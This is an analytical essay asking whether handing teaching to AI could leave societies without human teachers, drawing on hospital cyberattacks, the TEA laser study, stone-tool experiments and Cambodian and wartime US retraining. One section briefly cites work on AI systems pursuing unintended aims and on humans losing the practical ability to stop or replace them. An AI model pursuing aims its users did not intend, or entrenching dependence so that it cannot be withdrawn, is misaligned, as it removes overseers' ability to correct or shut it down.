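# Delegating teaching and training to AI, and the loss of the human capacity to pass on skills

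## The argument and the terms it uses

People have started to hand teaching, along with other work, to AI. AI systems tutor pupils, write lessons and take over routine tasks that juniors used to learn a trade by doing. One worry is that if AI does the teaching for long enough, few people may be left who can pass on a skill. A society that later had to take work back from AI would then lack people to relearn it from.

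In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system has watched the monitors, drafted the notes, checked the doses and trained the new nurses for twenty years. Then it stops working permanently. The nurses on shift are competent at the bedside, but hardly any have ever trained another nurse. The hospital now has to run its wards without the system while teaching several hundred people how to do so.

That hospital is invented, but cyberattacks have put real hospitals in a partly similar position. The University of Mississippi Medical Center's *This has pulled us together* (2026) describes nine days of disruption after an attack on 19 February 2026. A director of nursing quality there said that nobody had charted by hand for an extended period in nearly 15 years. Experienced nurses and the units' educators showed colleagues how to document care on paper, and an associate professor taught students and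 residents to write out orders. In 2024 an attack on Ascension, an American hospital chain, took key systems down for about a month. In *Hard Reboot*, an account by the union National Nurses United, a nurse recalls that by the end of her first shift the nurses had organised a crash course in paper charting, which many of the newer ones had never done.

Both accounts come from parties with a reason to praise the staff, and neither hospital had lost an AI system. Paper charting is also a small skill that a veteran can demonstrate within a shift. Still, both hospitals relied on people who remembered paper charting and could show it to others. Fifteen years is well within a working life, but after forty years most of those people would have retired.

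### Terms

*Delegation* means handing a task to an AI system so that people no longer regularly do it. A nurse who works out a dose herself and then has software check it has not delegated the calculation. A *practitioner* is someone who can do the work, whether or not they can teach it. A *mentor* is a practitioner whom a junior learns from on the job. Hospitals often call a nurse in this role a preceptor.

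Being able to do the work does not make someone a good mentor. *Effect of Nurses' Preceptorship Experience in Educating New Graduate Nurses*, a Korean study, notes that nurses often become preceptors without proper training in how to teach. They may lack *pedagogical content knowledge*, which is knowledge of how to teach a particular subject, including which mistakes beginners make and which explanations help.

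*Teaching capacity* is the number of people able to teach a skill, and how well and how fast they can teach it. The definition includes speed because bedside training ideally runs one to one, according to *Stakeholder Focus Groups to Inform a Technology-Based Strategy of Preceptor Support*. If each novice needs a year, ten mentors take ten years to train a hundred nurses, or about four if every novice becomes a mentor after that year. The definition includes quality because it can fall while the number of teachers stays the same. The nurses in *Professional development among newly graduated registered nurses* had worked for only 18 months, but they were among the most experienced on their wards and had to supervise novices because older colleagues had quit, as part of ordinary staff turnover.

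*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people cannot fully put into words and mostly learn by working beside someone who has it. Caring for a patient is an example from nursing. A nurse may show it "without the language to express the actions that follow", a phrase the preceptor study quotes.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill a person once had, through lack of practice. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work the person would have learned it from. A nurse who charted on paper until 2010 and is out of practice may need only a reminder, whereas one who has never done it needs instruction. *Relearning* is a group's recovery of a skill that few or none of its members still have. An *AI tutor* is an AI system that explains, sets practice and responds to a learner directly. A *chokepoint* is a sector that others need, has no ready substitute and is slow to rebuild.

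### Three kinds of loss

When AI takes over a kind of work, a society can lose the people who can do it, the people who can teach it, and the records of how they did it, though not necessarily at the same time. Teachers can disappear while practitioners remain, and the loss doesn't show in daily work. The invented hospital ran well until its system stopped. Records can outlast everyone who used them, but they can also be unavailable because they are stored in the system that failed. In Mississippi, the nurses had to recreate on paper what normally existed only on screen, and they kept the sheets in an old mailbox.

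One nurse's experience is harder to fit into this scheme. Lisa Watson, who works in intensive care at an Ascension hospital in Wichita, told KFF Health News that she had charted on paper for about half her career. After the attack, she nearly gave a critically ill patient the wrong drug because she could not scan it as usual. She still knew paper charting, but the routines that had once gone with it no longer existed. A nurse cannot fully do the work when her colleagues no longer know their part, so the loss of these shared routines is best counted as a loss of practitioners.

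The argument is mainly about the loss of teachers. A society can replace the practitioners it has lost as long as it still has teachers, but after that it must rely on records, which may not be good enough.

### Why a society might take work back

This matters mainly if people might one day want to take the work back because the AI system fails, someone withdraws it, or it turns out to be pursuing aims its users did not intend.

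Failure is the most familiar of these. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of attacks on health care in 13 countries, searched patient forums on Reddit, and catalogued 316 harms to patients. It does not measure how often an outage hurts someone, but it does show that hospitals lose their digital systems and that patients suffer as a result. The outages in Mississippi and at Ascension ended within weeks, so staff needed only a stopgap. Withdrawal can last much longer. A supplier may close, a government may ban a model, or an owner may cut off a customer or a whole country.

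A stranger reason is that AI may pursue unintended aims. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that the danger requires neither hostility nor consciousness. A system can pursue its specified objective and still produce results its designers would reject, because the specification left something out. The system would still be working, so people would have to choose to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to do so, yet find it increasingly hard because it has no workable alternative.

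In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) considers an AI that always acts in humanity's best interests. Krook argues that people would still lose critical thinking, decision-making and even social care, because deciding for themselves would only bring worse results. Krook counts that loss of autonomy as an existential harm in itself. The argument about teachers is narrower, since it applies only if the AI becomes unavailable or untrustworthy and people have to do without it.

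### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Much skill passes only from person to person.
2. Groups that relearned lost skills in the past relied on human teachers.
3. Delegating teaching to AI erodes human teaching capacity.
4. AI teachers may be unavailable or untrustworthy when people need to relearn.
5. Other sectors cannot rebuild without education.

The argument's conclusion is that a society that delegates teaching to AI may be unable to take work back from AI across the economy, or may be able to do so only very slowly.

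Without the first premise, the invented hospital could carry on using its manuals and recordings. The second premise is needed because, even if skill ordinarily passes from person to person, a determined group might still recover it by trial and error, working from documents and old equipment. If history has many such recoveries, a shortage of teachers leads to delays and mistakes but doesn't prevent people from regaining the skill.

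The third premise is that AI causes the shortage. This could be false even if AI tutors were used everywhere. Teachers who no longer mark homework might use that time for mentoring, and teaching capacity would then stay the same or grow.

Premise 4 matters more than it may seem, because a hospital that has lost its ward system could recover without human mentors if its nurses can learn from an AI tutor run by another company. The argument therefore requires the AI that teaches to fail along with the AI that does the work. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how separate services can fail together, either through a shared weakness or through a disruption that spreads from one to the next. How likely either is depends on why people are taking the work back. An outage at one supplier leaves the others running, but a ban might cover every system of a certain type. If a model were found to have been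 pursuing the wrong aims, people would have reason to doubt other models built the same way, including AI tutors, and a beginner would struggle to notice subtle errors in a lesson.

Without the fifth premise, the argument would apply only to schools, because hospitals, power companies and farms could train their own people from scratch.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They are probably not independent. For example, proof that people can learn most skills from manuals would weaken both of the first two premises. This kind of correlation makes the joint probability somewhat higher than 33%. Milder versions of all five premises can still support a milder conclusion, that relearning would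 be slower and more expensive than it is today.

### Recent writing that states parts of it

No single paper appears to state the whole argument. Several recent ones state parts of it, mostly parts that bear on premise 3.

*Delegating Before Learning* (2026), on how students use AI for professional messages, describes a loop close to never-skilling, in which a student with little confidence delegates a message, gets no practice, and so delegates the next one. Its data directly support only the first step, in that participants named low confidence as a reason for using AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who stop doing a task may also lose the ability to judge it, and that unchecked delegation threatens the apprenticeship pipeline inside organisations. It suggests sometimes giving people tasks they would not otherwise have received, and accepting a little inefficiency,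 to maintain their skills.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, distinguishes deskilling from what Yao calls capacity dissolution, in which the work still gets done but the people who rely on it can no longer explain, contest or repair it. Yao wants to protect, among other capacities, the ability to refuse automation and rebuild a practice afterwards, and does not count an opt-out as real refusal if it brings delay or worse service. Yao's main concern is accountability, though, and capacity dissolution can occur even in a society where specialists keep their skill and there are plenty of able teachers.

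*The enrichment paradox* (2026) comes closest to a mathematical version of the argument. Its model tracks human capability *H*, between 0 and 1, and the share of tasks people delegate, *D*. Delegation causes forgetting, while practice on the remaining tasks builds capability at a rate proportional to (*H* + ε)(1 − *H*). Here ε, set at 0.01, is the baseline capacity to relearn from almost nothing through education or training. It roughly corresponds to teaching capacity, and the model holds it fixed. In this model, Premise 3 would mean that ε falls as people delegate teaching, which would slow recovery further.

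The speed of recovery depends on whether delegation continues. The paper calls recovery from complete dependence possible but extremely slow, with a timescale of about 1/(αε), or 100/α, where α is the rate at which practice builds capability. That figure reflects only the initial pace. Growth speeds up as capability returns, so if delegation drops to zero and stays there, the same growth term takes capability, *H*, from zero to one half in about 4.6/α. The pessimistic reading is a better fit for a society that keeps delegating while it tries to recover than for one that has lost its AI.

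Much of this writing draws on a broader argument. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humans could lose control of their civilisation without a hostile takeover. As AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, those systems come to depend less on human participation and may drift away from human interests. A shortage of teachers would make this drift harder to reverse, but the paper's argument does not depend on such a shortage.

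The October 2026 analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki addresses reversal most directly. People who delegate important functions may lose the knowledge, resources or organisation needed to run them unaided. Delegation must then be reversible in practice, whatever formal right people have to withdraw it. Independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures for switching over would all make it easier to stop. The analysis is conceptual and offers no estimates. Its discussion of dependence does not address who would train successors to the retained experts, and its list of services that sustain modern civilisation (electricity, communications, transport, finance, health care, water and logistics) omits education.

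## Why a teacher passes on more than a written record

Premise 1 is that much skill passes only from person to person. The usual defence starts with Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, who argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Almost anyone can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Cyclists stay upright by steering in the direction they are falling, and most have never noticed that they do this. Telling a beginner the rule helps little, because nobody can apply it fast enough by thinking about it.

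Polanyi concluded that if a master cannot state the rules of a craft, an apprentice has to learn them by watching and imitating, including rules the master follows without knowing it. A craft that nobody practises for a generation would then disappear, usually for good. This is the strongest form of premise 1, but the examples of faces and bicycles do not support it. Many children learn to ride by trial and error, so people may be able to discover a skill for themselves even if nobody can put it into words.

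### Copying a laser

The best-known evidence on this comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. The laser is hard to build because it needs an even electrical discharge through the gas, and at that pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory had a TEA laser working in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

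In the summer of 1971 Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped, four involved someone moving for a longer stay. The source also had to be a practitioner. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

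In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later gave an example of what a visit taught. A circuit diagram shows how the parts connect but not where to put them. A builder working from the diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then so long that its inductance was too high for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working model would have built an awkward metal frame to raise the capacitor close to the electrode.

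Contact could also pass on mistakes. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. People who could build the laser did not fully know why it worked, so they could not tell a visitor which details mattered.

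The study supports premise 1 less strongly than it first appears to, because much of what the articles left out was secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the thing, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A later article gave far more detail, including scale drawings, machining instructions and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university team set out to build a laser from it, but first phoned its authors to check that the tolerances were right.

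The Canadians had no teacher. They got the first laser working by trial and error, while others told them the principle could not work. A French laboratory and a British defence laboratory were at most six months behind with a more advanced version. Collins's evidence covers about eighteen months, in which trained physicists who badly wanted the laser succeeded through contact with people who had one. He therefore does not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from publications, or reinvent it without them.

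It also gives an idea of how much teaching can interrupt the teachers' own work. One of the inventors told Collins that invitations to lectures and conferences had halted his development programme for a full year, during which he travelled 86,000 miles. The British defence laboratory, the main source of help for the others, became harder to approach as enquiries increased. A society with few practitioners left would face the same choice between having them do the work and having them teach it.

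### Five ways to learn to make a stone tool

Collins could only observe which laboratories had contact. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people to different kinds of contact in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*. They recruited 184 students at the University of St Andrews to learn to strike sharp flakes off a lump of flint with a hammerstone, one of the oldest human crafts. Each student had five minutes to learn, then made as many good flakes as possible from a single lump, and in most cases went on to tutor the next student. A trained experimenter started each chain. In the teaching conditions, tutors earned more if their pupils did well.

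Each of the five conditions allowed a little more contact with the tutor than the one before. In reverse engineering, learners had their own flint and hammerstone but saw only the flakes their tutor had made. In imitation, they could also watch the tutor at work. In basic teaching, the tutor could slow down, turn to give a clear view and adjust the learner's grip. Gestural teaching allowed any gesture, and verbal teaching added speech. The table gives Morgan and colleagues' estimates for the first learner in a chain.

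| Condition | Usable flakes made | Share of flakes that were usable | Usable flakes per 100 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 15.8 | 55% | 3 |
| Imitation | 18.3 | 58% | 4 |
| Basic teaching | 19.6 | 72% | 6 |
| Gestural teaching | 21.7 | 72% | 7 |
| Verbal teaching | 25.2 | 73% | 10 |

In a stone-knapping experiment by Morgan and colleagues, watching an expert helped learners little more than looking at finished flakes, probably because the strike is too quick for an observer to see where the hammerstone lands and at what angle. The share of usable flakes rose sharply once the tutor could slow down and correct a learner's grip, and learners did best overall when the tutor could speak. Morgan and colleagues write that usable flakes per strike quadrupled from learning with finished flakes alone to learning with speech, though the increase appears to be a little over threefold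 based on the rounded figures.

The advantage faded as learners with only five minutes' training taught the next person in the chain. Performance fell, and by the fifth person the conditions gave similar results. In the verbal chains, tutors said less, and a larger share of what they said was wrong. Advice about striking near the flint's edge lasted longer than advice about the edge's angle, which soon dropped out.

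Morgan and colleagues attribute this rapid decline to the short lessons, and expect that longer teaching mixed with practice would preserve more. They also cannot rule out that all five groups would have become equally skilled given enough time. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, a later study of the same question, puts the sample at only six to eight lessons from a trained tutor per condition and treats the extra benefit of speech as statistically weak. The safest reading is that teaching gets beginners started faster, by an uncertain amount.

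The experiment lacks the most useful comparison for premise 1, because nobody learned from a manual or a film. The imitation condition resembles a silent film shot from one position. A film with commentary could offer much of what made the other conditions better, such as a slower strike, a clearer view and a name for the angle that matters. But it cannot take hold of a beginner's hand or notice what that beginner is doing wrong.

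### When too few people learn a skill

Five-minute lessons reveal little about what happens to a skill over generations. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model for this. It describes a group of people who each have some level of skill, *z*. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, but a few end up better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment. In each round of learning, the group's average skill changes by

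Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here Δz̄ is the change in average skill, so a positive value means that the group is improving. *N* is the number of learners in contact with one another. The symbol α stands for how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and is large for skills that are hard to pick up. The symbol β stands for how widely the copies differ from one another, ε is a mathematical constant of about 0.577, and ln is the natural logarithm. (The α and ε in *The enrichment paradox* are different quantities.)

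The formula combines a gain with a loss. In Henrich's model the best person in a group of *N* stands above the average by β ln *N*, so a larger group has someone better to copy. Copying then costs α − βε on average. The group improves only if the gain is bigger than the loss, which requires *N* to be above a threshold:

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

A skill with α = 8 and β = 1 has a threshold of about 1,670 learners. With 4,000 learners, average skill changes by −8 + 0.577 + 8.294, or about +0.87, in each round. If the number falls to 1,000, the change is −8 + 0.577 + 6.908, or about −0.52, and the skill starts to decay. This happens because the group is too small to produce enough people who beat their model by luck, even though everyone is as intelligent and diligent as before. An easier skill with α = 5 has a threshold of about 83 learners, so it keeps improving at either size.

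Henrich designed the model to explain what happened to toolmaking in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanian Aboriginal people had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools had grown rarer over several thousand years and then vanished from the archaeological record, while stone tools improved slightly. The model predicts roughly this pattern, in which hard skills decay and easy ones survive.

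Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. The only type of artefact they accept as definitely abandoned is the bone point, which people made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. The same people went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. The model also leaves out practice, although a group that has lost its best performers could compensate by practising longer. And it assumes that learners copy the best person available, whereas studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. If they learn only from their parents, the link between population and skill disappears.

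Henrich's 2004 paper had already partly answered the point about parents. If learners copy the best person only a proportion *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the formula is multiplied by *p*. Skill then changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same. The disagreement is therefore about whether learners seek out the best performers at all once their parents have taught them the basics. Vaesen and colleagues see no good evidence that ancient populations did.

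Henrich also compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which has a similarly cold, wet climate. People in Tierra del Fuego had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes, so climate alone doesn't explain the simpler Tasmanian toolkit. Defenders of the model have replied that Vaesen and colleagues overlooked findings that link population size to linguistic complexity and to rates of innovation.

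Tests on other societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that weighed population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two supported a link between population size and complexity. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups. Among hunter-gatherers, however, several surveys described in *Expanding the causal menu* found that environmental risk predicted complexity better than population density did. The answer also depends on what counts as complex. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population matters much less in models linking it to complexity under Herbert Simon's definition, which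 concerns how far the parts of a thing depend on one another.

Henrich's model assumes that every learner can observe the whole population. *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution* (Baldini, 2013) gives learners realistically small circles of acquaintance, which makes it more relevant to a society that has delegated its teaching. In this variant, total population had little effect on average skill under a wide range of conditions. The number of people each learner could copy and the number of errors they made in copying usually mattered more. Even in a country of sixty million people, a trainee may never work beside anyone skilled.

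Henrich's model does not include written records, and adding them would change the result. In the model, a skill keeps decaying because each generation's best performer is a little worse than the last, and learners have nobody better to copy. If learners could instead copy a lasting record of an earlier master, they would still fall short of the master, perhaps by more than if they had learned in person. But the next generation would start from the same record and fall short by the same amount, so the skill would decline once and then stay level, provided that people could still follow the record.

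### What people can put on record

There are good reasons to think they could, which is the main question for premise 1. People now record far more than the laser builders did. A surgeon can film an operation from several angles, and a simulator lets a trainee repeat a procedure fifty times while it measures each movement. The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in 2000 that much tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, because writing it down costs more than anyone expects to gain. Their argument fits the laser's capacitor, since a photograph or one sentence about keeping the lead short would have been enough.

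Collins (2001) suggested in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that adding a little more information to experimental reports would help people reproduce findings that are hard to repeat. The paper examined a Russian measurement of how little energy a vibrating sapphire loses, which other scientists spent years trying to repeat.

Following any instruction takes some skill that the instruction leaves out. Collins's example in *The TEA Set* is algebra. A teacher can tell a class to change the sign of a term when moving it across the equals sign, but doesn't need to explain that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, or on Tuesday as on Monday, because pupils have already picked that up. People who write manuals rely on this sort of background without noticing, and readers who share it don't notice either, but after forty years of delegation readers might no longer share it.

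Some parts of a skill are easier to record than others. Dimensions, materials, layouts and the order of steps are easy to write down if the writer knows that they matter, but experts often don't know this. One scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised only from long experience that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. Filming the whole job helps because the camera also captures details that nobody thought to mention.

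Film also records timing well when the rhythm is always the same, but less well when the right moment depends on how the dough, the metal or the patient is responding. A learner then needs to see many different cases and know what to look for in each.

Feel is even harder to convey, because no sentence or film can show how hard to press. Instruments can replace some of it. A torque wrench, for example, indicates when a bolt is tight enough. A teacher cannot convey the feeling directly either, but can put the learner's hand in the right place and say "like that" when the pressure is right. The learner still has to practise, but spends less time practising the wrong thing.

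A teacher is probably hardest to replace when learners need to judge their own errors. Collins heard of a British group that built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser. The copy did not work, they could not tell which of many small differences was to blame, and they gave up. A troubleshooting guide covers the faults its author foresaw, and a simulator scores only what its designers chose to measure. But an experienced practitioner can often look at a failed attempt and see what went wrong, even if nobody has made that mistake before.

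How much this matters depends on the work. Someone learning to knap flint can see at once whether a flake is sharp, and more flint is cheap, so they can eventually learn by trial and error. A nurse learning to spot the first signs that a patient is deteriorating finds out hours later, if at all, whether they were right, and cannot be sure what caused the outcome. A wrong guess can also harm the patient, so no hospital could responsibly train nurses by trial and error.

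Some know-how is difficult even for a teacher to pass on. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, describes Collins's view that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any one person. The lost ward routines at the hospital in Wichita are a plausible example. One veteran can teach a colleague to fill in a chart, but the whole ward has to practise the routines together to restore them.

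Premise 1 is therefore too strong. The Canadians built their laser with nobody to copy, and people have revived some dead crafts without a living teacher. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a teacher usually saves learners time and mistakes. A teacher is necessary less often, mainly where learners cannot tell what they are doing wrong and cannot risk finding out by experiment. Losing teachers can still be serious in practice, because a six-month setback like the one badly made electrodes can cause in a physics laboratory would be worse in a hospital, which has patients to treat in the meantime.

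## How lost skills were relearned, with teachers and without

Premise 2 is that every group that relearned a lost skill relied on human teachers. A single clear exception would refute the premise as stated. The historical cases also help with the less clear-cut question of how much surviving teachers affected the speed and quality of a recovery. War, persecution, retirement and better substitutes, rather than AI, caused the losses in these cases.

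### Cambodian schools after 1979

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, closed the country's schools and singled out educated people for execution. *Education Under Occupation* (Clayton, 1999) cites estimates that the regime killed 75% of teachers, professors and education officials and destroyed 90% of school buildings.

Other estimates differ. Out's *Strategies and Policies for Basic Education in Cambodia* puts the share of teachers and higher-education students who died or fled at 75% to 80%. Im Sethy, who taught in the 1960s and later became education minister, told DW that about 20% of his colleagues survived. In a speech covered by The Phnom Penh Post's *Minister touts school gains*, he put the survival rate at 15% for professors, teachers and other intellectuals. Cambodia had a little over 20,000 teachers in the early 1970s, so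 these shares would leave between 3,000 and 5,000.

None of these figures is reliable. Clayton (1998), in *Building the New Cambodia*, traces some of them to unidentified "Soviet sources" and others to the government that replaced the Khmer Rouge and was extremely hostile to it. Some scholars also argue that the destruction varied a great deal between regions. The fate of the school buildings is disputed too. Wakabayashi and Kato, in *Human Resource Development*, write that the regime turned schools into prisons and detention camps but did not destroy them.

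The Khmer Rouge ran some village classes. *Education and Fragility in Cambodia* (Garakani, McCormac and colleagues, 2011) reports that the regime recruited illiterate peasants to teach them during the lunch breaks of 14-hour working days. So in 1979 Cambodia had few teachers and a cohort of children who had learned almost nothing for four years.

Individuals, most without credentials, opened the first working schools on their own initiative. The new government, which Vietnam had installed after invading, then asked for help. A senior official told Out that the ministry appealed to surviving teachers and anyone else who could read and write, required no licence, and opened classes "regardless of their quality". Some classes met under trees.

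Pupils returned quickly. Primary enrolment in 1979 was 200,000 according to Garakani and colleagues, or 510,000 according to Wakabayashi and Kato, and by 1980 it had reached about 900,000. By 1985 there were about as many primary pupils as children of primary age, but many of the pupils were older, and about 18% of children of that age were still not in school. Lower secondary enrolment grew from 4,800 in 1980 to 240,000 in 1989.

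Primary schools could expand this quickly because the skill they taught had survived outside the teaching profession. The Diplomat (2018) puts illiteracy after the genocide at almost 40%, while an older estimate cited in Out puts it at 55% in 1966. On either figure, about half of adults could read, and someone who can read can teach a child the alphabet without knowing much about teaching. Cambodia had lost its teachers but still had practitioners, and it put them to work as teachers.

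That was not an option for medicine or engineering, so foreigners filled the gap. Clayton's account of higher education shows how long they had to stay.

| Institution and year it opened | Foreign teaching staff | When Cambodians took over | Graduates by 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, dentistry and pharmacy (1979) | 10–20 Vietnamese doctors | 1983 | 977 |
| Teachers' Training College (1980) | About 40 Vietnamese professors | 1987 | 2,196 |
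| Technical institute (1981) | About 56 Soviet professors | Not by 1989 | 474 |
| Economics Institute (1984) | 35–40 Vietnamese professors | Partly, from 1986 | 400 |
| Agricultural Institute (1985) | About 56 Soviet professors | Not by 1989 | 184 |

The medical faculty and the Teachers' Training College replaced their foreigners soonest, and a likely reason is that neither began with beginners. Both took in students who had started their degrees before 1975. The Vietnamese doctors worked alongside the few surviving Cambodian ones to finish these students' training, and within about four years the faculty could staff itself. At the Teachers' Training College, 16 early graduates went to Vietnam for further study in 1981 and came back to teach in 1983. The technical institute also sent people abroad, to the Soviet Union, but none had joined its staff by the time the occupation ended in 1989.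 (The agricultural one had barely had time to produce a graduating class.)

When Clayton asked a Cambodian educator whether the country could have rebuilt its universities alone, the educator flatly said no, because it had no trained staff left. Foreigners came to Cambodia, and 2,650 Cambodians completed degree programmes in the Soviet Union, Vietnam, Cuba and Eastern Europe between 1983 and 1989.

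Borrowed teachers had their own aims. An education policy that Vietnamese advisers wrote for the ministry ranked political training above technical training, and university students had to take five courses in socialist thought. Some came to believe it, others slept through the classes, and many gave the expected answers to avoid failing. The students still qualified as doctors and teachers, so a teacher's agenda doesn't necessarily ruin the technical lessons, though this agenda was easy to spot.

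Relying on one group of donors also caused problems later. Much secondary and higher education in the 1980s used Russian, with Soviet textbooks and equipment. When Western donors replaced Eastern ones in the 1990s, teaching switched to English and, as Wakabayashi and Kato describe, the old materials became obsolete.

The quality of Cambodian education recovered much more slowly than enrolment. Throughout the 1990s, around 40% of first-graders repeated the year. In 1998 the average primary teacher had about 48 pupils, and those in urban schools had up to 87. The Diplomat attributes the rising ratio to more children entering school rather than to teachers leaving. Universities were still short of qualified lecturers twenty years after the Khmer Rouge fell, according to Times Higher Education's *Cambodia's universities rise from the killing fields* (1999), and the country offered no master's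 courses. *Education policy between persistence and change* (2025) describes a recovery that took more than 30 years with international support. About 95% of children now complete primary school, but Cambodia came near the bottom in PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds.

The killing of teachers in the 1970s explains only part of this. The schools were already weak before the war, because Prince Sihanouk, who ruled until 1970, built them faster than the country could train staff. Poor policy in later years may also be a cause. Donors have spent tens, perhaps hundreds, of millions of dollars on training Cambodian teachers since 1994, but this changed classrooms little. A study for Child Fund and Kampuchean Action for Primary Education (2016) gives several reasons: teachers earned about 40% less than people in comparable professions, school heads often owed their posts to politics,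 and training colleges recruited mostly from school leavers with poor grades.

Some of these faults have since gone. According to the World Bank's *Teaching Quality in Cambodia's Primary Education* (2025), starting pay more than tripled after inflation between 2013 and 2019, and half of the people who trained as teachers between 2014 and 2024 came from the top tenth of school leavers. Yet classroom methods in 2024 had changed little since 2012, and teachers' own mathematics had improved only slightly. One possible explanation is that new teachers copy the teachers they had as children, passing on poor practice along with good. Another is that 84% of teachers have a second source of income and most work only half the day at their school. The survey can't separate these explanations, and only the first would be a lasting effect of losing the teachers.

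### Turning workers into instructors

Cambodia used untrained teachers and accepted the results. The United States had a similar shortage of instructors in the 1940s, when its factories hired millions of people who had never done industrial work, but it had time to teach the instructors how to teach. No skill had been lost there, so the case is evidence only of how quickly a society can train practitioners to teach.

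The government set up Training Within Industry (TWI) in the summer of 1940. One of its early assignments was to address a shortage of lens grinders. Lens grinding took about five years to learn, so TWI split the trade into separate jobs. Newcomers could quickly learn one of the simpler jobs, while fully skilled grinders concentrated on the rest.

Its Job Instruction course consisted of five two-hour sessions for supervisors and experienced workers who already knew the job. It taught a four-step routine: prepare the learner, present the operation, let the learner try it, and follow up. To show why the routine was needed, the trainer tried to teach a member of the group an electrician's knot, first only by describing it and then only by showing it. Both attempts usually failed. The members then practised by teaching one another jobs from their own workplaces.

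Before teaching a job, instructors had to write down its main steps and the key points of each. A key point was anything that could spoil the work or injure the worker, or a knack that made the job easier. Writing these down could bring out the kind of detail that experts often fail to mention, such as the position of the capacitor in the TEA laser.

TWI's central staff trained a small group of senior instructors, who trained the people who ran the course in factories. Those people then trained supervisors. To stop the course from degrading along this chain, as advice did in Morgan and colleagues' flint experiment, TWI gave every trainer a detailed manual and told them to work from it rather than from memory. By the time the programme closed in 1945, just over a million people had received a Job Instruction certificate, and TWI had issued about 1.75 million certificates across all its courses.

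How well the million taught is harder to establish. In TWI's last survey of participating plants, managers at every plant reported cutting training time by at least a quarter, but they were reporting to the agency that had supplied the training. Nicola Bianchi and Michela Giorcelli produced much better evidence in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (2022), using records on all 11,575 firms that applied to the programme. Because TWI had too few instructors to serve every applicant, Bianchi and Giorcelli could compare firms that received training with similar firms that didn't. Trained firms performed better for at least ten years. The study measures how TWI as a whole, including its courses on managing people and improving methods, affected business results, so it cannot isolate the effect of Job Instruction on teaching.

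Training Within Industry (TWI) shows that a society with plenty of practitioners can train many passable instructors within five years. Its ten-hour course covered only how to teach, so it would have been useless in a factory where nobody knew the job.

### Māori language nests

Children can stop learning a language while many adults still speak it. By the 1970s, about 70,000 Māori in New Zealand spoke Māori fluently, less than a fifth of the Māori population. Most of these speakers were middle-aged or older, and very few children were learning the language at home. Tens of thousands of people could therefore still teach it, but most of them for only a few more decades.

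The response was the *kōhanga reo*, or language nest, a nursery where adults speak only Māori to the children. The first opened near Wellington in 1982. Older speakers, often grandparents, talked with the children, and parents usually helped run the nest. Hardly any of the elders had trained as teachers, but they did not need to explain grammar, because small children learn a language by hearing and using it. By 1993 there were more than 800 nests with over 14,000 children.

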